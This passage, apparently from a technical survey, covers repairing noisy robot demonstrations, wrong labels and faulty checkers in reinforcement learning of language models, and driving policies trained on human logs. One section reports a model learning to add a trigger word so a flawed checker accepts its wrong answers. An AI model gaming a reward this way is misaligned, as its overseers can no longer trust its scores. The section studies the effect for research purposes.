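With 20 per cent of the states false, a filter that accepts half of the states also rejects many correct ones, at least 30 per cent of the total. This loss was worthwhile here because a looser filter let too many false entries into the diffusion models' training data. But when the filter accepted only 30 per cent, the policy did much worse than one trained on the unrepaired noisy data, even though about 5,000 of the 10,000 pairs remained after the repair. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to lost coverage. The strictest filter keeps the most typical records, so it may well have removed most of the grasps.

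Chen and colleagues justify the 50 per cent setting with the common assumption that at least half of any dataset is normal. That assumption doesn't explain why 50 per cent worked so much better than 40, since both are well below the true share of clean entries. Without running the policy, a developer couldn't easily tell that a slightly stricter filter would ruin it.

The benefit of repair also depended on the kind of noise. With uniform noise, the success rate was 72 per cent with repair and 75 per cent with plain cloning. Uniform noise spreads false entries evenly, so few are in unusually sparse areas. Repair helped much more when the false entries were all offset in the same direction, raising the success rate from 9 to 76 per cent for one such type of noise. But only a fifth of the states and actions were offset. If an instrument reads high for every patient, the filter has no correct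 readings to compare with the false ones.

The repair also changed which learning method was best. On noisy data, cloning succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts and Diffusion Policy, a more elaborate imitation method, in 26 per cent. On repaired data, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 97 per cent and cloning in 91 per cent. Like EDAC, Diffusion Policy had the best result on good data but was more easily harmed by bad data.

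These demonstrations came from trained programs, and the errors in them were added noise. People who teach robots also hesitate, take detours and make poor choices, all of which the log records accurately. Chen and colleagues' method isn't designed to remove or correct demonstrations with these flaws. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how to select from human demonstrations.

### Deleting records or repairing them

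A developer who can identify the false records could delete them, but this leaves less data to learn from. In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested deletion on the running robots by removing every record whose state they had falsified. The learning methods still did not fully regain their scores on clean data, particularly when the dataset was small.

Missing steps are especially harmful to the Decision Transformer, which needs unbroken sequences. If 30 per cent of the steps are missing at random, the chance that 20 steps in a row remain is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in 1,000. But 49 per cent of the pairs of neighbouring steps remain, so methods that learn from single transitions lose much less usable data.

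Liu and colleagues instead repair the records with two diffusion models, one to detect false entries and one to correct them. An ordinary diffusion model would soon learn to reproduce the false entries in its training data. To prevent this, they train the detector only on records with so much added noise that clean and damaged ones look much alike. The detector takes 11 consecutive steps as input and estimates the noise in the middle one. They then train the second model on the entries that appear clean and use it to correct the others.

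For normally distributed errors, Liu and colleagues derive how far the detector's score for a damaged entry stands out from its score for a clean one:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\iota^2\,\bar\alpha}{(1-\bar\alpha)\,\sigma^2}$$

Here ι is the size of the error, σ is the detector's prediction error, and ᾱ measures how much of the original signal remains after the added noise. Halving the error makes the damaged entry stand out a quarter as much, so the method should be much better at finding large errors than small ones.

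The table gives average scores for randomly damaged data, before and after repair. It covers 12 datasets: the running robots (with all the runs and with a tenth of them), the kitchen, and the hand tasks (with 1 per cent of the runs).

| Method | False states, before | After | False states, actions and rewards, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 10.2 |
| IQL | 24.9 | 37.4 | 19.0 | 34.0 |
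| Robust IQL | 24.7 | 40.2 | 22.9 | 37.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 | 58.3 | 32.7 | 41.0 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 51.9 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 55.7 |

When only the states were false, a kind of damage that Xu and colleagues' correction does not address, repair made the plain Decision Transformer perform as well as the robust one. When all three parts were false, the robust version scored higher on unrepaired data (51.8) than the plain version did on repaired data (41.0), and it did better on nine of the 12 datasets. Liu and colleagues' claim that repair lets standard methods outperform their robust versions in nearly all cases therefore doesn't hold for the Decision Transformer under this damage.

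CQL scored about zero on the hand tasks before and after the repair, so its average of 3.8 in Xu and colleagues' tests is probably due more to the small datasets, or to the method itself, than to the false entries.

Repair didn't make up for scarcity in these tests either. The Decision Transformer averaged 42.1 without repair on the full running-robot datasets, in which 30 per cent of the states were false. On a tenth of the runs, it averaged 20.1 without repair and 32.6 with it. IQL also scored higher on the full damaged data (28.1) than on the small repaired data (15.8).

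Liu and colleagues also replaced 30 per cent of the actions with zeros, which resembles a hospital record that omits a bolus. The average score on the running robots fell from 60.2 on clean data to 8.3, and repair raised it to 36.5. Liu and colleagues don't name the learning method behind these scores. The other 70 per cent of the actions were correct. Repair would have far less information to use in Raimann and colleagues' study, where the hospital record lacked most boluses of noradrenaline and adrenaline.

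The detector also has to avoid flagging correct entries. When Liu and colleagues set a stricter threshold, the detector flagged more clean entries as noisy, and the needless repairs made the data less accurate. The method works best when states change smoothly, and they list abrupt changes as a limitation. A running robot's joints usually move smoothly, but a haemorrhage can make a patient's blood pressure fall suddenly. A repair based on neighbouring readings might replace the low reading with a normal one, erasing the event that the policy most needed to learn about.

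## Experiments with language models: training on wrong answer labels

In the robot experiments, the policy learns from a fixed set of records. Language models often learn by writing new answers throughout training, so the only stored data are the questions and the answers labeled as correct. Unlike an offline policy, the model can try out different answers. But if a labeled answer is wrong, the model gets wrong rewards every time the question comes up.

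### How a stored answer becomes a reward

This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The question is the state and the model's whole answer is the action. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example 16.
2. A checker, usually a short program, compares each answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
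3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the group's average.
4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s}$$

where rᵢ is the reward for that answer, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If four of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Now suppose that the stored answer is wrong and that two of the model's wrong answers match it. Those two get +2.65, and all the others, including the four right ones, get −0.38.

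If none of the model's answers match the wrong label, every reward is 0 and the question has no effect on the model. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) therefore distinguishes wrong labels that the model can produce (active) from those it can't (inactive).

GRPO also uses clipping. Once an update has changed the probability of a word by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction.

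### Wrong labels and wrong checkers

A reward can be wrong because the label is wrong or because the checker makes a mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Programs that check mathematical answers rarely accept wrong ones, but on average they reject 7 to 14 per cent of right ones, for instance because the model wrote 0.5 and the label is 1/2. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 per cent were right. Language models used as checkers tend instead to accept wrong answers. One of them accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems.

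### Large gains from wrong labels

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that wrong labels hardly mattered for some models. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4 per cent before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct label | 29.1 |
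| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

To make the wrong labels, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training question from the model before training and used the most common one as the label. They kept only the questions where this answer differed from the stored one. The wrong labels were therefore mistakes that the model already tended to make.

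Shao and colleagues suggested that training on wrong labels could help because many of the labels were close to the right answer, so the training rewarded mostly sound reasoning. They also suggested that it rewarded the model for finishing its answer in a form the checker could read.

Part of the gain came from the model answering with Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9 per cent with code and 28.0 per cent without. Training on any of the flawed rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90 per cent or more. Making the untrained model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent.

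The starting score is also disputed. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, mentions an objection that the untrained model should have scored 64.3 per cent. From that baseline, wrong labels would have raised the score by about 9 points and correct labels by about 14. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team found a meaningless prompt that raised the model's score by 19.4 per cent without any training.

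The effect was mostly limited to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when Shao and colleagues trained them on wrong labels or random rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the flawed rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the model's training data cutoff.

### Many of the wrong labels were right

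Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the dataset stored only one, and sometimes the checker failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They then used two language models to look for every valid answer to each problem and compare them with the label, and checked samples of the decisions by hand. They removed 16.4 per cent of the labels, which left 12,769 problems.

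Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on the remaining labels than after training on correct ones. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two sets of competition problems. Zhu and Kang found that no share of wrong labels was harmless and that the drop in score grew steadily with the share, from 1.5 points when 10 per cent were wrong to 9.8 when all were.

On MATH-500, wrong labels came within 5 points of correct ones in Shao and colleagues' test, and the gap was only about 4 points larger in Zhu and Kang's. The two tests differed more on the box reward, which wrong labels beat by about 10 points in Shao and colleagues' test but only matched, or did slightly worse than, in Zhu and Kang's. Zhu and Kang's result therefore leaves little evidence that wrong labels teach the model anything beyond how to present an answer.

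With one attempt per problem, the model trained only on wrong labels did slightly better than the untrained model. With several attempts, the untrained model solved more problems, by up to 6.1 points. Training had made the model more likely to repeat its usual answer and less likely to find another. Its average reward during training was 149 per cent higher than with correct labels, because the model easily reproduces its own common mistakes. A developer who looked only at the reward would conclude that the wrong labels were working better.

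Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels. The trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than the untrained model, even though it would rarely produce most of these numbers. GRPO's normalisation may partly explain this. If one answer in 16 matches the label by accident, its advantage is +3.87, far more than a right answer gets on an easy question.

### Replies, and the gain from random rewards

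Shao and colleagues revised *Spurious Rewards* in February 2026, a month before Zhu and Kang's paper appeared. The new abstract omits the gain from wrong labels and says that random rewards can produce large gains without "genuine capability improvements". The conference version recommends training on useless rewards as a control, as Li and colleagues did for simulated robots.

Zhu and Kang's correction doesn't explain the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, since those rewards don't depend on labels. Shao and colleagues attribute this gain to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a word's probability. With a 20 per cent limit, a word with a probability of 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which it can't reach because no probability exceeds 1, but a word with a probability of 0.01 reaches its ceiling at 0.012. Clipping therefore restrains rare words more than common ones, and random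 rewards can strengthen whatever the model already does most, such as writing code. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the gain became inconsistent and depended on chance.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) explains the gains differently, arguing that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers and tries to locate the parts of the network that retrieve them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees with both the clipping and memorisation explanations, because the clipping effect is too small and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. It argues that training on random rewards mainly changes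 how varied the model's answers are. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang's second test used real human mistakes. In BIRD, a public dataset, each question about a database comes with a query meant to answer it. The checker runs the model's query and the stored one and compares the results. If a question asks how many customers placed an order but the stored query counts orders, the model gets a reward for counting orders.

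In a random sample of 600 examples, 372 (62 per cent) were faulty. One researcher proposed a correction for each, and a second verified it independently. Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version.

This is stronger evidence than the mathematics test, because the errors were real and the loss appeared in all five models, including ones from outside the Qwen family. The test questions had also been corrected, so a model couldn't gain by repeating the dataset's usual mistakes. But the training set was small, and each model went through it ten times, which may have made the errors more harmful than they would be in a larger set. Both versions of the training set contained about 600 examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether deleting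 the faulty examples, which would have left only 228, would have worked as well as correcting them.

### When errors only slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse when a model can still learn from a faulty checker. Let ρ₀ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ₁ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ₁ and a wrong one earns ρ₀. The difference is

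$$J=(1-\rho_1)-\rho_0$$

which is the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0. Under GRPO, the share of wrong answers to a question, p, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer, and if it is negative, they take over. At zero, there is no systematic change.

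Suppose the checker accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones, so that J is 0.7. When half of the model's answers are wrong, it learns about 70 per cent as fast as with a perfect checker, and in this analysis it eventually becomes just as accurate. If the model never gives a right answer, p is 1 and it learns nothing, even with a perfect checker.

Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs and found the predicted change of direction at J = 0. But training stops long before the point where theory predicts equal accuracy with clean and partly wrong rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, so J alone doesn't determine how much the score drops. The prediction of equal final accuracy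 also fails when training includes a common penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on how the errors are grouped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), reversing all the rewards in up to 15 per cent of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10 per cent of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. One possible reason is that when all 16 answers in a group are wrong, reversing every reward leaves them equal and produces no update, whereas reversing only one or two gives those wrong answers a large advantage.

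### Correcting the reward

If the developer knows ρ₀ and ρ₁, it seems possible to undo the checker's errors. Write r for the true reward and r̃ for the observed one. The average observed reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r]=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, solve this for r to get the backward correction:

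$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an observed reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The corrected reward then averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0 for a wrong one, which match the true rewards.

In ordinary GRPO this correction has no effect. If the observed rewards in a group of four are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards are 1.286, 1.286, −0.143 and −0.143, with a mean of 0.571 and a standard deviation of 0.714, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. Subtracting the mean removes the correction's shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes its change of scale. The correction cancels in this way whenever every answer in the group has the same two error rates.

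Cai and colleagues point out this problem and replace the normalisation to avoid it. They subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group, then divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. Subtracting that average still removes the shift, so the update is just 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as large, without GRPO's usual rescaling of each group. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the new scaling and not from knowing the error rates. Training on uncorrected rewards with the same scaling would separate the two effects. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that its correction is exact for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but only approximate for the standard version.

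Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only ρ₁. It weights an accepted answer by ρ₁ and a rejected one by ρ₁ − 1, which here are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one, so on average training pushes down the probability of wrong answers only. Subtracting the group's mean would cancel this correction too, so they omit that step.

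The false rejection rate, ρ₁, is estimated during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 80 answers and rejects 120, and the language model overturns two of the 12 rejections in its sample. That suggests 20 false rejections in all, so ρ₁ is 20/(80 + 20) = 0.2. With a real checker, this method raised average scores on six mathematics tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points for the four models. The gain was much larger in a simulation where false rejections depended on the format of the answer. The forward correction reached 31.9 per cent in that simulation, compared with 17.6 without correction and 20.3 for the untrained model.

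### Errors tied to particular questions

Both corrections assume that the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. A wrong label breaks this assumption, because the checker then rejects every right answer to that question. If a third of the wrong answers match the label, J for that question is 0 − 0.33 = −0.33, and training pushes the model towards that wrong answer. The average J can still look safe. It is about 0.87 if 10 per cent of questions have such labels and the checker makes no errors on the rest.

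A constant correction doesn't help here because answers that match the wrong label still get a higher reward (1.286) than correct answers (−0.143). Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with the true error rate, along with four other modified algorithms, on data with 50 per cent wrong labels. None did consistently better than plain GRPO. On the database queries, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data.

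The test of the forward correction may not have been fair. According to Zhu and Kang's appendix, every algorithm calculated advantages the way GRPO does. If the forward weights went through that step, they cancelled out and the method was plain GRPO. On one of the database models the correction did significantly worse than GRPO, which suggests that the two weren't identical, although the difference could be chance. In any case, the assumption behind the correction doesn't hold for wrong labels.

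Other experiments with errors tied to questions look more encouraging. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions. A Qwen model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. Reversal rewards every wrong answer to a question equally, so it doesn't strengthen one frequent mistake as Zhu and Kang's labels do. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two studies' results differ because they tested different kinds of error.

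That is probably right, but the losses are also closer to each other than the papers' conclusions suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost about 4 points when they reversed 40 per cent of questions, and the best algorithm in Zhu and Kang's test lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 with 50 per cent of labels wrong. The dispute is partly about whether such a loss is small. The choice of model may matter more, since a Llama model collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment when they reversed only 30 per cent of questions. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

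### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi mainly conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, and wrong labels lower accuracy gradually. Errors do the most harm when the model can cause the checker to accept wrong answers. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent.

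The value of J before training doesn't predict whether the model will learn to exploit the trigger word. If 1 per cent of wrong answers contain the word, J is 0.99. But a wrong answer with the word gets the same reward as a right one and is easier to write, so the model learns to include it. Once every wrong answer contains the word, J is zero. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

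Each type of error needs a different remedy. For wrong labels, only re-checking the labels worked in the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed. For errors that the model can trigger, researchers have tried periodically replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one. They had to do this every two steps to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept producing the outputs that triggered the errors.

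## Tests of driving policies trained on recorded human driving

Many developers of driving policies still start from logs, which are recordings of human driving from cars fitted with cameras, radar and other sensors. They do this because a driving policy, unlike a language model, can safely try out new actions during training only in a simulator.

### What driving logs lack

If a dangerous situation arises on average once in a million miles, the chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 miles of logs is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models on 5.6 million miles driven by Waymo's safety drivers. A log of that size would almost certainly contain the situation, but only five or six times on average. If the situation arose only once in 100 million miles, the chance that the same log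 would contain even one example is about 5 per cent.

Collecting more data brings smaller and smaller gains. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared versions of SMART, an imitation model, trained on different amounts of human driving. They tested each version in 10,000 simulated scenes where the other road users followed their recorded movements.

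| Human driving in the training data | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 30 hours | 52 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes where the model caused a collision | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.9% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 30 minutes halved the collisions, but halving them again at the other end of the table took about 40 times as much data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a similar pattern for predictions of the driver's path. It estimates that, starting from 8,192 hours of data, cutting the error in the final position by 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, and cutting it by 3 per cent would take about 29,000 more.

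Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures in closed-loop simulation also fell as they scaled up training. For the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suggest that driving models need more data for their size because some kinds of driving are rare.

Logs also contain few recoveries from mistakes, the gap behind the compounding errors described earlier.

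### Missing and misplaced objects

Many driving policies receive a list of boxes, one for each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, instead of raw images. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 17,371 missing boxes in the training images of KITTI, a public collection of street scenes, along with 5,533 misaligned boxes and 829 boxes labeled with the wrong class. Most of the missing objects are small in the image, and only 944 are more than 40 pixels high. The count also includes objects in areas that KITTI marks to be ignored. *AutoVDC* (2025) found 39 wrong boxes in the KITTI test set it used, but that figure doesn't include missing boxes.

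Moving objects cause a systematic error in box labels made from laser scans. The scanner sweeps across the scene, so it measures different parts of a passing car at slightly different times. If a sweep takes a tenth of a second, a car at 25 metres per second moves 2.5 metres during the sweep. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in three datasets, with fast-moving objects the worst affected. These errors changed benchmark scores by more than a new method typically improves them. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that wrong labels can make a model look better or worse than it is.

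All this evidence concerns object detection. Few studies seem to measure how such errors change a planner's driving. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian whose bounding box is missing, the record shows a car braking on an empty road. A policy cloned from this record may learn to brake for no reason, or to treat braking as noise.

Removing bad records can also remove important driving situations. Acerbo and colleagues calculated the speed of the car ahead from successive radar positions. When another car cut in, the radar switched to the nearer vehicle, and the calculation gave an impossible deceleration. They filtered out these scenes, so the policy never trained on cut-ins.

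### Copying the previous action

A policy can learn the wrong behavior even from accurate logs, because a driver's next action is usually the same as the last one. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the log holds 15 records per second. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right in 449 of the 450 records, but it never starts moving when the light turns green. Training favors this shortcut because correctly predicting the one change adds so little to the score.

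A policy can learn to repeat its previous action even when that action isn't an input, since the car's speed reveals most of it. A test on held-out logs would not reveal the problem, because the recorded speed comes from a human who did move off from the light. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Imitation Is Not Enough* that closed-loop training makes policies less prone to such misleading correlations. In a simulator, a policy that repeats its own actions stays stopped at the light and misses any reward for progress.

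### Waymo's test of imitation with a reward

Lu and colleagues tested whether a reward could make up for missing examples. They used more than 100,000 miles of Waymo's driving data from San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments. Their method, BC-SAC, looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

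The first term is the total reward when the policy drives in the simulator. The second rises when the policy gives a higher probability to the human actions in the log D, and λ sets how much imitation counts. In situations that the log covers well, both terms guide the policy. Elsewhere it has to rely mainly on the reward, which is

$$R=\min(d-1,\,0)+\text{clip}(e-1,\,-2,\,0)$$

Here d is the gap in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the car's distance in metres from the edge of the road, negative if it has left the road. The clip keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car that is at least a metre from the nearest vehicle and at least a metre inside the edge gets 0. One that is 0.3 metres from another vehicle and 0.4 metres inside the edge gets −0.7 − 0.6 = −1.3. The reward doesn't cover traffic rules, comfort or progress, so the policy has to learn these from the human examples.

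Misplaced boxes would distort this reward as well as the state. If a vehicle is 0.3 metres away but its box is placed a metre too far away, d becomes 1.3 and the penalty disappears.

To group the scenes by difficulty, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on about 86,000 segments that people had labelled. It predicts whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss when driving a segment in simulation. The hardest 1 per cent are the segments with the highest predicted risk. They used difficulty as a substitute for rarity, which is hard to measure directly.

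The table gives the share of segments in which each policy hit something or left the road. All four policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) lets the policy drive in the simulator and trains it to behave like the recorded human drivers, without a reward for safety. Progress is the distance the policy covered relative to the distance the human driver covered.

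| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Whole test set | Progress, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

The failure rate on the hardest scenes fell from 4.21 to 2.59 per cent, which is the reported 38 per cent reduction. There are about 1,200 test segments in this group, so each of three training runs had about 31 failures instead of 51.

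On the whole test set, BC-SAC did slightly worse than closed-loop imitation and covered less distance. Lu and colleagues don't report results for the easy scenes separately. If the test groups were comparable, BC-SAC would have failed in about 3.9 per cent of the easier half and imitation in about 2.7 per cent. These estimates are rough because the difficulty groups come from a different set of segments.

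Slow driving may explain part of this. The other vehicles replay the log and can't brake for a car that falls behind its human counterpart. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each method on hard scenes. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and six of closed-loop imitation's, a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car had departed from the log. Adding a small reward for progress made BC-SAC cover more distance without much loss of safety.

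The choice of training data mattered almost as much as the method. Cloning failed on 9.74 per cent of the hardest scenes after training on all 6.4 million segments, but on 5.79 per cent after training on 400,000 hard ones. With the 40,000 hardest segments, its failure rate rose to 7.66 per cent. BC-SAC's rates on the same three training sets were 3.72, 2.59 and 3.61 per cent, so the reward reduced the harm from scarce data but didn't remove it.

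### Adding recoveries to the data

Developers can create the missing recoveries by disturbing the car. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) describes adding noise to the expert's controls so that the car gradually drifts, then recording how the driver corrects it. The policy trains only on the driver's corrections, because training on the noise would also teach it to drift. The same work used cameras mounted to the left and right of the centre. Their images look as if the car were off course, so the developer changes the steering label to the angle that would steer the car back.

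A cheaper method shifts the recorded car's position by computer and calculates a path back to the lane. Acerbo and colleagues rejected this method because, in a small dataset, paths that no human drove could act as misleading outliers and distort the human driving style they wanted to copy. They didn't test whether this happens.

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) reports related results from simulated tasks other than driving. With 1,000 demonstrations, disturbances that pushed the system off course generally improved the cloned policy, because the expert's corrections widened the range of situations in the data. Noise in the expert's own choice of actions often made the policy worse. Whether a perturbation helps therefore seems to depend on whether the recorded action is a good response to it. With only 10 demonstrations, adding noise to the actions made results vary widely from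 run to run.

Acerbo and colleagues instead added a large penalty to the training loss whenever the planned path would cross a lane boundary or reach the car ahead. In simulation, their policy stayed in its lane, unlike the plain clone. It still broke a safety limit in some other tests, where the car ahead drove slowly.

### Finding failures and retraining on them

*DeFIX*, by Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues (2022), starts with the failures that a policy actually has. It works in the simulator CARLA as follows:

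1. Train a policy to imitate a rule-based autopilot, and improve it with DAgger.
2. Run the policy and record where it crashes, breaks a rule or gets stuck.
3. Rebuild one of those places as a short scenario, and train a separate policy there by reinforcement learning.
4. Train a classifier to decide at each moment which policy should drive, then return to step 2.

Dagdanov and colleagues added only one policy, which learned to get past a stationary vehicle, and report 15 per cent better route completion and a 3 per cent better driving score than the closest competing method. But they trained and tested in the same simulated town, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on unfamiliar streets. The method also can't fix a failure that the simulator never produces.

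*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the delivery-vehicle company Nuro, uses an imitation model to propose several paths and reinforcement learning to choose among them. One value function estimates progress and another estimates risk. Suppose the risk limit is 0.1 and the proposals are to continue (value 5, risk 0.3), slow down (value 3, risk 0.05) or stop (value 1, risk 0.01). The policy slows down, because that is the most valuable option within the limit. If every option exceeded the limit, it would take the least risky one. Booher and colleagues trained the system in simulation and then ran it on real vehicles. But if all the proposals come from an imitation model, the policy can't choose a manoeuvre that the model never suggests.

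More recent work applies similar ideas to policies that drive from camera images. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the plan of a pretrained model and uses reinforcement learning to adjust its path and speed. Such training takes a lot of computation because the simulator has to render new images at every step. *OPTED* (2026) reduces the number of steps with a method like DAgger, in which the expert is a teacher program that doesn't need images. *DriveZero* (2026) uses no images during reinforcement learning. It trains one policy in simplified scenes based on logs, then teaches a camera-based policy to reproduce the first policy's paths.

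### Self-play

Self-play replaces most of the human data with simulated driving. Copies of the same policy control all the cars in a scene, so the traffic becomes more competent as the policy learns. The best-known example in driving is Gigaflow, a 2025 system that trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human demonstrations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites Gigaflow's reported rate of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

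The policy meets far more near misses this way than any log contains, but it may also learn habits that people don't share. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore trained a clone on a small amount of human driving and penalised the self-play policy for differing from it. The penalty is proportional to

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \tau(a)\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

where τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the clone and the policy give to action a. Suppose the clone waits with probability 0.9 and pulls out with probability 0.1. A policy with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.04, while one with 0.1 and 0.9 gets 1.76. The rest of the reward is simple: +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

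The policy caused collisions in 2.1 per cent of test scenes without human data and in 0.7 per cent with 30 minutes of human driving. SMART, with 52 days of human driving, caused collisions in 1.6 per cent. The policy's collisions were also milder with human data. The share in which the impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent.

The policy left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenes, up from 0.6 per cent without human data, and the share of scenes it completed without any failure stayed at about 97 per cent. With only ten minutes of human driving, it caused fewer collisions than without any, but its total collision rate rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent. The 30-minute figure excludes the street layouts, starting positions and destinations, which came from Waymo's recorded scenes. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving for the same purpose,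 but this requires much more human data.

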